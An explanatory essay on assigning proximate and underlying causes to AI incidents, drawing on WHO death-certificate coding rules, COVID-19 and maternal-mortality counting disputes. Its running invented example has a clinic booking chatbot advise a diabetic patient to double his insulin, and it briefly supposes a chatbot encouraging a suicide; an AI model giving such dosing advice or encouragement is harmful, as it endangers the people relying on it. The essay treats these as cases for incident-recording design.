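# Assigning proximate and underlying causes to AI incidents, with lessons from death certificates

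## What a death certificate and an AI incident record have in common

A death certificate is the legal record of a person's death, on which a doctor states the cause. Governments compile these statements into mortality statistics, such as how many people died of heart disease in a given year. An AI incident record, a much newer kind of document, describes an event in which an artificial intelligence system played a part in harm or, in some collections, in a near miss. For both records, harm tends to come at the end of a series of events, and whoever fills in the record has to decide which of them to write down as the cause.

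Doctors and statisticians have worked on how to assign causes of death since the nineteenth century, and they share a standard form, a definition and a book of rules. People who record AI incidents do not yet share any of these. There seems to be no long published comparison of the two fields, so the parallels drawn here are inferences. The facts about each field come from its own manuals and histories.

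The *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), the World Health Organization's manual for the current International Classification of Diseases, gives the example of a person who trips on a carpet, breaks a hip and dies of pneumonia. There are three true answers to what killed this person. The ward doctor might name the pneumonia, the surgeon might name the broken hip, and a relative who had meant to tack down the carpet might name the carpet.

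In an invented AI incident, a clinic buys a chatbot to book appointments and also lets it answer questions about medicines, to save its night staff some calls. A man with diabetes asks what to do about a missed insulin injection, and the chatbot's answer is to double the next one. He does, his blood sugar falls dangerously low, and an ambulance takes him to hospital. The double dose, the chatbot's advice, and the clinic's decision to let a booking tool answer medical questions all caused the harm.

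The question of what caused a death can have several answers, and more facts would not reduce them to one. *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith, 2011) quotes at length an example from the biostatistician Raymond Pearl, in which a woman has an operation for breast cancer, develops pneumonia afterwards and dies. Without the cancer she would not have had the operation, without the operation she would have died later, and without the pneumonia she might have been cured. Pearl concluded that the choice of cause depends on one's point of view, or on the definitions and rules that people agree to use.

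### How the certificate lays out a chain

The designers of the international certificate made room for the whole chain. Part 1 has four lines, (a) to (d), with the words "due to" between them. The doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on line (a), whatever brought it about on line (b), and so on down until the chain runs out. The instruction in UN ESCAP's *Medical certification of cause of death* (2017), a guide from the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, is to put the underlying cause on the lowest line used. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death from outside the chain. On that form the two events look like this. (WHO's example has nothing in Part 2; the lung disease is an addition, to show what the space is for.)

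| Place on the form | The death | The invented AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, line (a): terminal cause | Pneumonia | Patient injected a double dose of insulin |
| Line (b), "due to": intermediate cause | Hip fracture | Chatbot advised doubling the dose |
| Line (c), "due to": underlying cause | Tripped on carpet | Clinic let a booking chatbot answer questions about medicines |
| Part 2: contributing condition | Chronic lung disease | Patient lived alone, so help came late |

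The terminal cause is the condition or event closest to the harm. Doctors also call it the immediate cause, and the South African Medical Research Council, SAMRC (2025), describes it as "proximate" in a flyer. Lawyers use "proximate cause" to mean a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability, which is a good reason to prefer "terminal". The medical publisher MDedge defines an intermediate cause as a condition that came before the immediate cause and produced it.

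Mortality statistics classify each death by its underlying cause. WHO defines this as the "disease or injury which initiated the train of morbid events" that led directly to death, or as "the circumstances of the accident or violence which produced the fatal injury". The second half of the definition allows an accident involving a carpet to be recorded as the underlying cause instead of a disease. WHO chose the first link in the chain of events because public health measures prevent deaths by breaking that chain, and breaking it at the start prevents all the later events.

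Beside each condition, the doctor writes how long it had been present, counting from its onset rather than its diagnosis. UN ESCAP's *Cause of death on death certificate Quick Reference Guide* includes a specimen that lists 4 hours for a brain haemorrhage and 4 months for the cancer in the brain that caused it. Causes come before their effects, so the intervals should not get shorter further down the form. If they do, someone has probably written the chain in the wrong order. Timestamps would allow the same check in the clinic case, where the chatbot's new permissions might date from March, the advice from eleven at night and the injection from ten minutes later.

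A certifier and a coder share the work. The certifier, usually the doctor who attended the patient, decides what led to what. WHO leaves this to clinical judgement and bars software that offers certifiers a list of diagnoses, on the grounds that prompts narrow the answers. The coder, who may be a clerk or a program, turns the entries into codes and selects a single underlying cause by written rules, usually accepting what the certifier wrote. Sometimes the rules override a medically sound sequence because a later step matters more for public health, and WHO admits that some of its instructions may look wrong to a doctor. National offices must still follow them, because a country that corrected the apparent errors on its own would make its figures harder to compare with those of other countries.

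### Where the underlying-cause rule came from

Moriyama and colleagues introduce the question of how far back a certifier should go with a joke from *Huckleberry Finn*, in which a man stubs his toe, takes poison, falls down a well and breaks his neck, and some "numskull" blames the toe. They comment that the toe lies too far back in the sequence. WHO's guide requires each step of a sequence to be a complication or an effect of the previous one. The poisoning was not an effect of the stubbed toe, which merely came before it. The broken hip was an effect of the trip over the carpet, so the trip can be part of the sequence even though it might also seem too far back.

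William Farr, who began compiling England's mortality statistics in 1839, looked for the earlier causes of a death for the same reason investigators do today, to prevent similar deaths. He traced some cases of "dropsy", a swelling that doctors had once accepted as a cause of death, to scarlet fever, and then asked how a child with dropsy had caught the fever. "To be able to prevent death, the primary cause is of first importance," he wrote, because the other causes follow from it.

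Agreeing on a common list of causes of death took decades. After an international congress in 1853, Farr and Marc d'Espine of Geneva were asked to draft one, but they could not agree on how to arrange it and brought two lists to the next meeting, in 1855. The list that caught on was by Jacques Bertillon, chief of statistics for the city of Paris, and the International Statistical Institute adopted it in 1893. Clerks also needed a way to choose between causes when a certificate named two diseases, so Bertillon wrote rules for this, which each country then altered. The certificate forms varied too. Those in France, Germany and the Netherlands had a space for the cause of death but no instructions for filling it in. The American form had a line for a "contributory (secondary)" cause, which, as Moriyama and colleagues point out, confused the question of which condition led to which with the question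 of which mattered more.

In April 1948, delegates from 29 countries met in Paris to revise the International Lists of Diseases for the sixth time. In *The Sixth Revision of the International Lists of Diseases*, written soon afterwards, the Canadian statistician J. T. Marshall reports that the delegates unanimously accepted the new list on the first day. He also reports that the committee behind it had come to see causes of death as the conditions that start the train of events, rather than merely the terminal ones. According to WHO's *Cause of death*, the conference agreed to use the underlying cause for primary tabulation. WHO regulations then bound member states to the death certificate form and the coding rules unless they entered a reservation.

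American officials had tested the new rules beforehand on a batch of real certificates. Moriyama and colleagues report that coders agreed with one another more often under the old American rules, provided they applied those rules only to Part 1. The officials adopted the new rules anyway, because it made little sense to run a campaign teaching doctors to name an underlying cause and then ignore what the doctors wrote.

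### What AI incident records hold

The best-known public collection of AI incident records is the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated, meaning that it played an important role in the chain of events. The test for this, discussed in a later section, is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Editors gather source documents about an event and attach them to one record with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Other fields list the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.

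None of those fields records the order of causes. A careful editor can fit a causal chain into the description, but the form has no equivalent of the death certificate's "due to". The AIID also hosts separate classification schemes, one of which covers technical causes of failure. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that nobody has applied any of them across the full database.

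The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds its cases in news reports. Its definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, but not near misses.

Companies must also report some incidents to regulators. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act sets a deadline of 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a reportable event. On the European Commission's template, companies state what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave root causes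 to the final report. Under the OECD's proposed reporting framework, the reporter states whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. That wording could revive the old American muddle, since "direct" might mean nearest to the harm or most important to it.

The same few parties appear in all these records. A developer builds the system, a deployer puts it into service, and a user operates it or talks to it. In the clinic case, these are the chatbot company, the clinic and the patient. A firm that builds a tool for its own staff may be all three. The AIID has no separate field for users. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who selected, operated, authorized or intentionally used the system, so a hospital and a fraudster can both be listed as deployers.

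Causes can be grouped roughly by party. A model flaw is a fault in the system's behaviour, such as the wrong advice about insulin. A deployment choice is a decision about where and how to use the system and who supervises it. Misuse is using the system to cause harm or against its intended purpose; if the patient had posed as a nurse to get past a refusal, misuse would have been part of the causal chain. Atherton and McGregor offer editors a slightly different set of lenses, misuse, failure and security, which can overlap. None is specific to deployment choices. The security lens covers some of them, when an attacker exploits a system with unsafe permissions, but the clinic had no attacker. An editor would probably file the case under failure, which describes line (b) but not line (c).

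### Where the likeness stops

Each person dies once, and where registration works well, the family needs a death certificate for the burial and the inheritance. Moriyama and colleagues call cause-of-death statistics mainly a by-product of that legal process. Statisticians therefore know how many deaths there were before anyone debates the causes. This is less true where most people die at home without seeing a doctor. WHO recommends "verbal autopsy" in those places, which is an interview with relatives or caregivers about the symptoms.

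Nobody has a comparable total for AI incidents, partly because nobody has settled what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues' open problems include when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many people. If the clinic's chatbot gave the same advice to forty patients and six followed it, that might be one incident or six. Under the AIID's rules, the patients who ignored the advice would usually not count, but one whose pharmacist stepped in at the last moment would count as near harm. The OECD's definition would exclude that patient.

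Somebody also has to notice an event before it can be recorded. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though the operators were watching for trouble. Public databases depend on what becomes public, often through the press. Atherton and McGregor warn that rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting are likely to be overrepresented, and that harms inside private organizations may be underrepresented. They do not regard the AIID as a complete census and add that a country with no records may still have had incidents. A death certificate can be wrong about the cause but is rarely wrong about whether somebody died, whereas an AIID record may rest on an allegation that later reporting overturns.

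### Prevention, statistics and blame

The best answer to what caused a harm depends on why someone is asking. For prevention, the useful cause is one that somebody can remove. The underlying cause is a sensible default target. SAMRC tells doctors to target it, and in the carpet example, tacking down the carpet would have prevented both the fracture and the pneumonia. But a later link is sometimes a better target, because breaking the chain at any link prevents the harms that follow. A ward that gets its hip patients out of bed sooner may prevent the pneumonia without knowing about the carpet. In the clinic case, the developer could make the chatbot refuse questions about doses, which would also protect patients at every other clinic tempted to do the same thing.

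Mortality statistics require one cause per death so that the counts for each cause add up to the total number of deaths. Moriyama and colleagues quote the American physician John Shaw Billings as saying, around 1900, that the more fully a doctor described a death, the harder it could be to assign it to a single heading. Marshall cautioned that comparing the resulting tables over twenty years shows how often doctors used a particular term, which need not match how often people had the disease. Likewise, a chart of AI incidents could show misuse rising only because people used that label more often.

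A court assigns blame by asking who owed a duty of care to whom and failed in it. The party at fault may have supplied any link in the causal chain, or only a condition in Part 2. Moriyama and colleagues ask whether the cause most useful in law would also be the most useful for public health, and there is no reason to expect that it always would be. Atherton and McGregor insist that an AIID record is not a finding of legal liability or of technical causation. Someone who enters the clinic's decision on line (c) is claiming that the chain began there, but this leaves open whether the clinic was negligent and whether the developer should have warned it.

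These purposes conflict when a single form has to serve them all. A clinic that expects its regulator to treat an "underlying cause" as an admission of fault has a strong incentive to stop at line (b) and write that the chatbot gave a wrong answer. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what AI incident reports are for.

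## How one underlying cause is selected from a death certificate

On a well-completed certificate, the underlying cause is the first entry on the lowest used line of Part 1. WHO describes most certificates as straightforward, but others may list causes in the wrong order, put two diseases on one line, or give a vague condition in Part 1 and the disease that caused it in Part 2. Coders follow twelve written steps because two coders relying on their own judgement could pick different causes from the same certificate.

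The coder follows steps SP1 to SP8 to find the starting point, the condition that began the reported sequence. In steps M1 to M4, the coder checks whether a special rule replaces that condition with another. The choice is "tentative" until the last step and may change several times.

The practice of finding a cause and then modifying it predates ICD-11. CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), the American manual for the previous classification, ICD-10, has coders find the "originating antecedent cause" and then check six modification rules, lettered A to F. As of August 2026, WHO's online draft of its guide keeps all twelve ICD-11 steps.

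### Usefulness before medical correctness

Every country must follow the coding rules, even where they look wrong to a doctor. WHO's stated aim is "the most useful mortality statistics possible". Anyone who finds an apparent error can report it online, and WHO will either explain the rule or correct it for every country at once. Until then, an error distorts every country's figures in much the same way, so they remain mostly comparable.

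Usefulness also affects which causal links a coder may accept. By default, coders trust the certifier. They accept even a sequence that looks improbable if an unreported step would explain it, although they do not add a code for that step. But WHO keeps a list of links that coders must reject. They may not accept a condition as due to something that began after it, or most cancers as due to any other disease. They also may not accept suicide as due to anything, so if a certifier writes that a suicide was due to depression, the coder will not take depression as the starting point.

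The suicide rule keeps suicides together in the statistics instead of counting them under depression, chronic pain or cancer. It would be a poor rule to copy for AI incidents, because a database that adopted it could never record a chatbot's encouragement as the underlying cause of a suicide, however clear the transcripts were.

### Finding a tentative starting point: SP1 to SP5

The coder first assigns a code to every condition on the certificate, because many of the rules depend on particular codes. (Those codes are also useful in their own right, as a later section explains.)

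At SP1, if the certificate has only one condition, that condition is the starting point. At SP2, if the doctor used only one line of Part 1, the coder takes the first condition on that line. For example, if the line reads "Myocardial infarction and diabetes mellitus", the starting point is myocardial infarction (a heart attack).

Step SP3 applies when a certificate uses several lines. The coder checks whether the first condition on the lowest used line could have caused everything above it. In a WHO example, line (a) lists liver metastases (cancer that has spread to the liver), line (b) lists bronchopneumonia and line (c) lists stomach cancer. Bronchopneumonia cannot cause liver metastases, so the doctor's sequence is wrong as written. But stomach cancer could have led to both of the other conditions, so it becomes the tentative starting point, and nobody has to correct the sequence first.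 In the clinic case from the previous section, the decision to let a booking chatbot answer questions about medicines would pass this test, because it led to both the bad advice and the double dose.

If the lowest line fails the test, the coder goes on to SP4 and looks for a sequence that works. The coder starts at the terminal cause and moves down one line at a time, reading each line from left to right and selecting the first condition that could have caused the one already chosen. The last condition in this "first-mentioned sequence" is the tentative starting point.

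Sometimes nothing on the next line could have caused the terminal cause. In one of WHO's examples, line (a) lists liver metastases, line (b) a stroke and line (c) atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. Stomach cancer appears only in Part 2. A stroke cannot cause liver metastases, so under SP5 the coder selects the terminal cause, the metastases. This is a bad answer because the cancer must have spread from somewhere, but the next step corrects it.

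### How the order of entries changes the result

Because conditions are read from left to right at SP4, the order in which a doctor writes them can affect which one is selected as the underlying cause. Probably few doctors have this in mind when they fill in the form. WHO's example is again the patient who tripped on a carpet, but this time the patient also has heart disease. The two certificates below list the same five conditions.

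| Place on the form | Hip fracture written first | Heart failure written first |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, line (a) | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Line (b) | Hip fracture and heart failure | Heart failure and hip fracture |
| Line (c) | Tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis | Coronary atherosclerosis and tripped on carpet |
| Starting point | Tripped on carpet | Coronary atherosclerosis |

Suppose two death certificates give pneumonia on line (a) and list a fracture and heart failure on line (b), but in opposite orders. Either condition could have led to the pneumonia, so the coder takes the one listed first and traces its causes through the lines below. The death with the fracture listed first is recorded in the statistics as an accidental fall, and the other as heart disease.

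Another version of the certificate lists the fracture first on line (b) but the atherosclerosis first on line (c). The starting point is still the carpet, because coronary atherosclerosis does not cause hip fractures, so the coder has to pass over it. Only the order on line (b) affects the result here.

A doctor who wrote "heart failure and hip fracture" may have meant that the heart failure mattered more, or may have just thought of it first, and the coder cannot tell which. The rule of selecting the condition written first gives the same answer every time for the same certificate. Comparable statistics need that consistency, but it is not evidence that the answer is right.

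An AI incident form with the same layout would have the same weakness. Suppose the clinic had also cut its night staff, and the patient rang and got no answer before he asked the chatbot. Line (b) would hold the chatbot's advice and the unanswered call, and line (c) would hold the decisions about the chatbot and the staff. The starting point would be the chatbot decision if the editor happened to write the advice first, but the staffing decision if the call came first, and the case might then drop out of a count of harms that began with AI. Having the editor mark which entry mattered more would be safer than inferring it from the order.

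### Looking for a better answer: SP6 to SP8

At SP6 the coder checks whether something else on the certificate obviously caused the tentative starting point. One of WHO's certificates lists sepsis on line (a), peritonitis (inflammation of the abdominal lining) on line (b), and "appendicitis with rupture" in Part 2, the space for conditions outside the chain. Peritonitis can cause sepsis, so the coder selects it as the tentative starting point at SP3. But the burst appendix obviously caused the peritonitis, so it replaces peritonitis as the starting point even though the doctor listed it in Part 2.

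Coders must rely on WHO's list of which pairs of conditions qualify as obvious cause and effect. WHO requires that there be "no doubt" about the relationship, which is a stricter test than whether the coder would have accepted the link if the doctor had written it. The coder may look for an obvious cause on the same line, on lower lines and in Part 2, but never higher up the form, and may not choose a cause that began after its supposed effect. The coder then repeats the search from the new condition until no obvious cause remains. On the certificate with liver metastases, SP6 leads the coder to the stomach cancer in Part 2.

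The order of conditions in Part 2 can matter too. If the doctor lists both a mesenteric embolism (a clot that blocks blood supply to the bowel) and a ruptured appendix there, either could explain the peritonitis, so the coder takes the one the doctor wrote first.

SP7 deals with ill-defined conditions. Suppose that Part 1 has only "respiratory failure" and Part 2 has "mesenteric embolism". At SP2 the coder picks respiratory failure, the only entry in Part 1. But respiratory failure is on WHO's list of ill-defined conditions, so the coder goes back to SP1 as if the doctor had never written it. The embolism is now the only condition left and becomes the starting point. If every entry is ill-defined, the coder has to keep the one already picked.

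At step SP8, the coder does much the same with conditions that are unlikely to cause death. If a doctor writes "hearing loss" in Part 1 and "ischaemic heart disease" in Part 2, the coder discards the hearing loss and starts again.

WHO allows for a minor condition to be the start of a fatal chain. On one certificate, tooth decay led to an abscess under the jaw and then to sepsis, and the coder keeps tooth decay as the starting point. On another, a patient with a migraine took too much paracetamol and died of liver failure. The coder passes over the migraine and selects the liver failure, as a reaction to the treatment. The exception for tooth decay seems worth borrowing. An AI incident database might reasonably ignore a trivial software fault that was merely present, but it should keep one that started the chain of events.

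### Replacing the starting point: M1 to M3

By the end of SP8 the coder has a starting point that fits the definition of an underlying cause fairly well. The modification steps can move the answer away from that definition, and one of WHO's certificates shows how far:

- Line (a): myocardial infarction
- Line (b): coronary atherosclerosis
- Line (c): generalised atherosclerosis

The chain is medically sound and in the right order. Generalised atherosclerosis could have caused both conditions above it, so the coder selects it at SP3, and nothing in SP6 to SP8 changes that. At M1 the coder checks a list of special instructions. Under one of them, when a certificate with atherosclerosis also mentions coronary disease, the coronary condition is preferred, so coronary atherosclerosis becomes the tentative underlying cause. The coder has to repeat M1 after every change, and this time a similar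 instruction for coronary disease with a heart attack makes the heart attack the underlying cause. The heart attack is also the terminal cause, the last event in the chain, although the underlying cause is supposed to be the condition that started the chain.

WHO's reason for such replacements is again public health, and CDC refers to "overriding epidemiological reasons" for preferring another condition. Here the reason is presumably that atherosclerosis is so widespread that a table of deaths from it would be less useful than a table of deaths from heart attacks. That may well be right, but because of these replacements, readers can't assume that a published underlying cause came first.

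Some of the special instructions apply if the other condition appears anywhere on the certificate, while others apply only if the doctor reported it as an effect. For example, if a doctor writes that chronic kidney disease was due to atherosclerosis, the coder records hypertensive renal disease (kidney disease connected with high blood pressure), even though the certificate does not mention blood pressure. If the doctor instead lists the kidney disease in Part 2, the underlying cause is still atherosclerosis.

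In step M2, the coder replaces a general term with a more precise one from elsewhere on the certificate. For example, "intracerebral haemorrhage" in Part 2 replaces "stroke" in Part 1. Two entries can also combine into one code, as when tuberculosis and meningitis become tuberculous meningitis.

If M1 or M2 has changed the answer, the coder returns to SP6 under M3 to look for an obvious cause of the new condition, unless the doctor has already given that condition an acceptable cause. Without this exception, the coder might undo the changes just made. In a WHO example, a certificate lists sepsis on line (a), "arterial disease, arterial embolism of left leg" on line (b) and colon cancer in Part 2. Under M2, the coder selects the embolism, the more precise term, then returns to SP6 and selects the cancer as its obvious cause. If the doctor adds "atherosclerosis" on line (c), the coder does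 not return to SP6, so the embolism remains the underlying cause and the death is classed as circulatory instead of cancer.

An AI incident database could also have good reasons to count a later cause in the chain instead of the first. If it does, it should record both the starting point and the cause that replaced it, so that readers can see what the rule changed.

### Injuries, treatment and poisoning: M4

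When somebody dies of an injury, the underlying cause is the event that produced the injury. In WHO's example, the certificate lists, from the top, "extensive haemorrhage", "traumatic amputation of right leg" and "run over by a bus". The underlying cause is being run over by a bus, not the amputation.

The coder would have reached the bus at SP3 anyway, because it is on the lowest line. The injury rule matters more when the earlier steps end at a wound. No code from the injury chapter of ICD-11 can stand alone as an underlying cause, so the coder has to find a code for the circumstances. If the doctor has not described them, the coder can use only a general code for an unspecified unintentional cause. WHO assigns that code to the death of a patient whose tube delivering heart drugs was accidentally removed, because the certificate does not describe the accident.

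When someone dies from an injury, the coder records a "main injury" as well as the underlying cause. If a worker falls from scaffolding and has a bruised arm and a fractured skull, the fall is the underlying cause and the fractured skull is the main injury. The bruise is too trivial to count. The coder uses a ranked list to choose between serious injuries. Brain injuries rank above multiple chest injuries, but only when both are in the same part of the form. Chest injuries in Part 1 take precedence over brain injuries in Part 2.

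WHO applies similar reasoning to medical devices. A patient depended on a balloon pump in the aorta, a hurricane cut the power, the pump stopped and the patient died. Nothing was wrong with the pump, so the coder records the storm as the underlying cause. By the same logic, if an AI tool that monitors patients stopped working because a hospital lost power, the record should not list a model flaw. The storm code does not show whether the hospital should have had a backup.

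M4 also applies when the steps so far have led to a surgical procedure. If the certificate gives the reason for the operation, the coder selects that reason. For example, if a woman bled to death after a caesarean section for prolonged labour, the coder records prolonged labour as the underlying cause. The statistics then show the original problem, but they can also hide harm done by the treatment. An equivalent rule for AI incidents would file the clinic case under diabetes, because diabetes was the reason the patient needed advice.

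For poisoning by several substances, the coder first checks whether the doctor singled one out. If the doctor writes a heroin overdose in Part 1 and puts the other drugs in Part 2, the coder accepts heroin as the most likely cause. If the doctor lists cocaine, heroin, diazepam and amitriptyline together, the underlying cause is poisoning by multiple drugs. The coder then adds a code for the drug most likely to have killed the patient, using a priority list with heroin at the top. If the doctor lists alcohol and one drug together without indicating which was the main cause, the coder selects the drug. Unlike the rule for hip fracture and heart failure, the priority list does not depend on the order in which the doctor wrote the causes, unless two drugs are in the same priority group.

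The last part of M4 is to check whether a woman's death should count as a maternal death. WHO can issue special instructions for a named emerging disease, as it did for COVID-19, and these take priority over the ordinary steps.

### Software that applies the rules

Much of this work is mechanical enough for programs to do. WHO's plan for the rules includes decision tables that specify, code by code, which sequences to accept and when to replace a starting point. Because the tables use codes instead of words, they work in any language, and both people and programs can use them. The *ICD 11 COD app user guide* for DHIS2, a health information platform, describes WHO's own selection program, DORIS, as a "digital mortality rule engine" that automates the choice of underlying cause. Iris, an older program that many statistical offices use with ICD-10, also turns doctors' written diagnoses into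 codes before selecting the underlying cause.

A program will go back to SP6 as consistently on the ten-thousandth certificate as on the first, but it has only the certificate to work from, as a human coder does. If the doctor wrote "heart failure and hip fracture" in no particular order, the program will still return coronary atherosclerosis. WHO asks for a manual check when a diagnosis does not seem to fit the patient's sex, but nothing on the heart failure certificate would look inconsistent. An AI incident database could automate selection in the same way once its editors had agreed on rules, and people would then need to check a sample of the records against the original reports.

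## Deciding whether the AI system was a cause at all

The selection rules apply only to what the certifier has written, so they cannot settle whether a condition belonged on the certificate. For AI incidents, that earlier decision is often the harder one. For example, a driver may crash with a navigation app running that uses machine learning to predict traffic. Someone has to decide whether to include the app in the incident record, even though it may have had nothing to do with the crash.

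Mortality statisticians also have to separate causes of death from conditions that were merely present. In recent decades they have had trouble doing this for COVID-19 and pregnancy, and in both cases the choice of method greatly changed the number of deaths attributed to each.

### Deaths with COVID-19 and deaths from it

WHO's *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19* (2020) gave doctors a definition of a COVID-19 death early in the pandemic. A death is due to COVID-19 if a person with a probable or confirmed case dies of an illness that fits the disease, without fully recovering between the illness and death, and there is no clear alternative cause, such as an injury. One specimen certificate is for an infected patient who died of shock from a torn aorta after a car accident. The underlying cause is the accident, so this is not a COVID-19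 death, though the doctor may list COVID-19 in Part 2 if it seems to have made the injury worse.

This definition favours counting a death as caused by the infection. Once the illness is consistent with the infection, nobody may attribute the death to an earlier disease such as cancer, even if the cancer made the infection so severe. A positive test without such an illness is not enough.

At first, England's official daily count of coronavirus deaths included anyone who had ever tested positive and later died, whatever the cause. A man who recovered in April and died after falling off a ladder in July would have been counted. On 12 August 2020, the government began counting only deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Lawless (2020) reported in *UK slashes official virus death toll by more than 5,000* that the change cut the United Kingdom's total from 46,706 to 41,329.

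The error had been growing. *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths* (Heneghan and Oke, 2020) gives figures for England alone, where the new limit removed about 13% of all deaths counted so far but more than 70% of July's, which dropped from 2,086 to 574. This is probably because few people were dying of the disease by July, while the number who had ever tested positive could only go up.

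A count of AI incidents based on use would probably drift in the same way. As more people talk to chatbots, more of those who come to harm will have talked to one recently, whether or not it made any difference. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without knowing how much people were exposed to each system, and the July figures illustrate why.

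A 28-day limit is easy to apply, but it is still based only on timing. It excludes a patient who dies of COVID-19 on day 40 and includes one who dies after falling off a ladder on day 20. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) instead used death certificates, which record a doctor's judgement about each death. *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* (Seghezzo et al., 2024) explains the ONS's two categories. Deaths "involving" COVID-19 are those with the disease recorded anywhere on the certificate, and deaths "due to" COVID-19 are those with it recorded as the underlying cause.

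For England and Wales from March 2020 to September 2023, the Office for National Statistics counted 208,230 deaths involving COVID-19 and 173,035 due to it. Doctors had mentioned it in Part 1 of the death certificate for only 167,201, so coders must have taken the underlying cause from Part 2 in several thousand cases. The ratio of deaths due to COVID-19 to deaths involving it also changed over time, so nobody could have used a fixed correction to work out one count from the other. In England, COVID-19 was the underlying cause in 95.2% of the deaths involving it in April 2020, but in only 59.0% in June 2022 (Office for National Statistics, 2023).

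An AI incident database could publish separate counts of incidents in which the AI system was a cause and incidents in which it was only present, if its editors had recorded which was true in each case.

### What a checkbox did to maternal deaths

A maternal death is the death of a woman during pregnancy, or within 42 days of its end, from a cause other than an accident that the pregnancy brought about or made worse. American death certificates used to miss many of these deaths because doctors did not mention the pregnancy. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, from CDC's National Center for Health Statistics, the written causes failed to identify up to half of them. In 2003 the standard certificate therefore gained a checkbox for whether the woman was pregnant or had been in the past year, and the states adopted it one by one until 2017.

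The pregnancy checkbox on death certificates identified deaths that doctors' wording had missed, but it also flagged people who had not been pregnant. In 2013, doctors certified 147 women aged 85 or over as pregnant or recently pregnant, according to *Good News* (2024), a press release from the publisher Elsevier. The head of Louisiana's maternal death review committee told NPR's *How bad is maternal mortality in the U.S.?* (2024) that it was very common to find the box ticked for, say, a 70-year-old man.

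Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, used the staggered adoption of the checkbox to measure its effect, comparing rates just before and just after each state introduced it. They found that the checkbox added an average of 9.6 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births to the recorded rate. When they assumed that every state had the checkbox throughout, or that none did, the estimated national rate did not change significantly between 1999 and 2017.

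Such an increase can happen even when doctors are careful. Maternal deaths are rare, so a very small error rate across all other deaths can produce as many false cases as there are real ones. Rossen and colleagues tested error rates of 0.25%, 0.5% and 1%. Suppose a hospital group adds a box marked "AI involved?" to its harm reports and receives 100,000 reports, and an AI system was a cause in 500 of them. If staff tick the box on all 500 but also wrongly tick it on 0.5% of the other 99,500, they add about 498 false cases, and about half of the ticked reports are wrong.

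### Two series and the argument between them

In 2024 the epidemiologist K. S. Joseph and colleagues counted maternal deaths again, ignoring the pregnancy checkbox and including a death only if the doctor had named a pregnancy-related cause somewhere on the certificate. NPR reported that this method gave a rate of 10.4 per 100,000 live births for 2018 to 2021, little different from the rate for 1999 to 2002. Under the official method, the rate rose from 9.7 to 23.6 between those periods, according to NYU Langone, where one of the paper's co-authors works. News reports often compare the 10.4 with an official rate of 32.9, but the higher figure is for 2021 alone, the worst year of the pandemic for these deaths.

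Joseph's team also found 46 times as many maternal deaths among women with cancer as before, and judged that most of these women died of cancer while they happened to be pregnant. NCHS defends counting at least some of these deaths. Pregnancy may delay or reduce a woman's cancer treatment, in which case it played a part in her death. A ticked pregnancy box doesn't show whether this happened, because it doesn't record how her doctors treated her.

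CDC replied that Joseph's method was known to produce "a substantial undercount". It gave ProPublica the example of a pregnant woman who dies of high blood pressure and whose doctor writes only "hypertension". Joseph's method would miss her death, which the pregnancy box would catch. Rossen and colleagues had already suggested that doctors may write less about a pregnancy once there is a box for it, which would also lead to an undercount. If so, nobody can recover the old statistics by ignoring the box.

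The official maternal mortality rate rose and then fell after every state had the pregnancy checkbox on its death certificates. Congressional Research Service's *Maternal Mortality Trends in the United States* (2026) gives 17.4 deaths per 100,000 live births for 2018, 32.9 for 2021 and 17.9 for 2024. Robert Anderson, CDC's chief of mortality statistics, accepted that the count had gone from too low to too high, but was "fairly confident that the increases since 2018 are real", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Maternal mortality crisis may be greatly overstated by measurement change, study finds*. He is probably right about much of the 2021 peak. Part of it could still be an artefact, because a constant error rate produces more false maternal deaths when more young women die from any cause.

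A later study of data from 2000 to 2023 supports a position between the two camps. According to CIDRAP's *Death certificate changes inflate US maternal fatalities, yet rates clearly peaked*, the study linked the box to 6.78 extra deaths per 100,000, with a wide margin of error (1.47 to 12.09), but still found a peak during the pandemic.

The total may be nearly right even when many of the individual records are wrong. Rossen and colleagues cite a study of four states in which death certificates identified 62% of the true cases, and 68% of the cases they identified were true. If the whole country were like that, the missed deaths would slightly outnumber the false ones. That would be tolerable for a national rate, but about a third of the records behind it would be wrong. People read an AI incident database one record at a time, so it wouldn't help them that the errors cancel out in the total.

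### What to put on the form instead

A single box marked "AI involved?" would probably have similar results. It would find cases that free text misses, which is a good reason to have one. But it would also pick up incidents involving navigation apps, and some reporters would tick it without explaining what the system did.

WHO's death certificate has separate questions for whether the woman was pregnant and whether the pregnancy contributed to her death, while the American certificate has a single pregnancy box. An AI incident form could likewise separate "Was an AI system in use?" from "Did it contribute to the harm?", and require anyone who answers yes to the second to explain how in a sentence. Joseph and colleagues want the American box to serve only as a "first-step screen", with someone assessing the clinical circumstances before a death counts as maternal. Review committees in many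 states already work this way.

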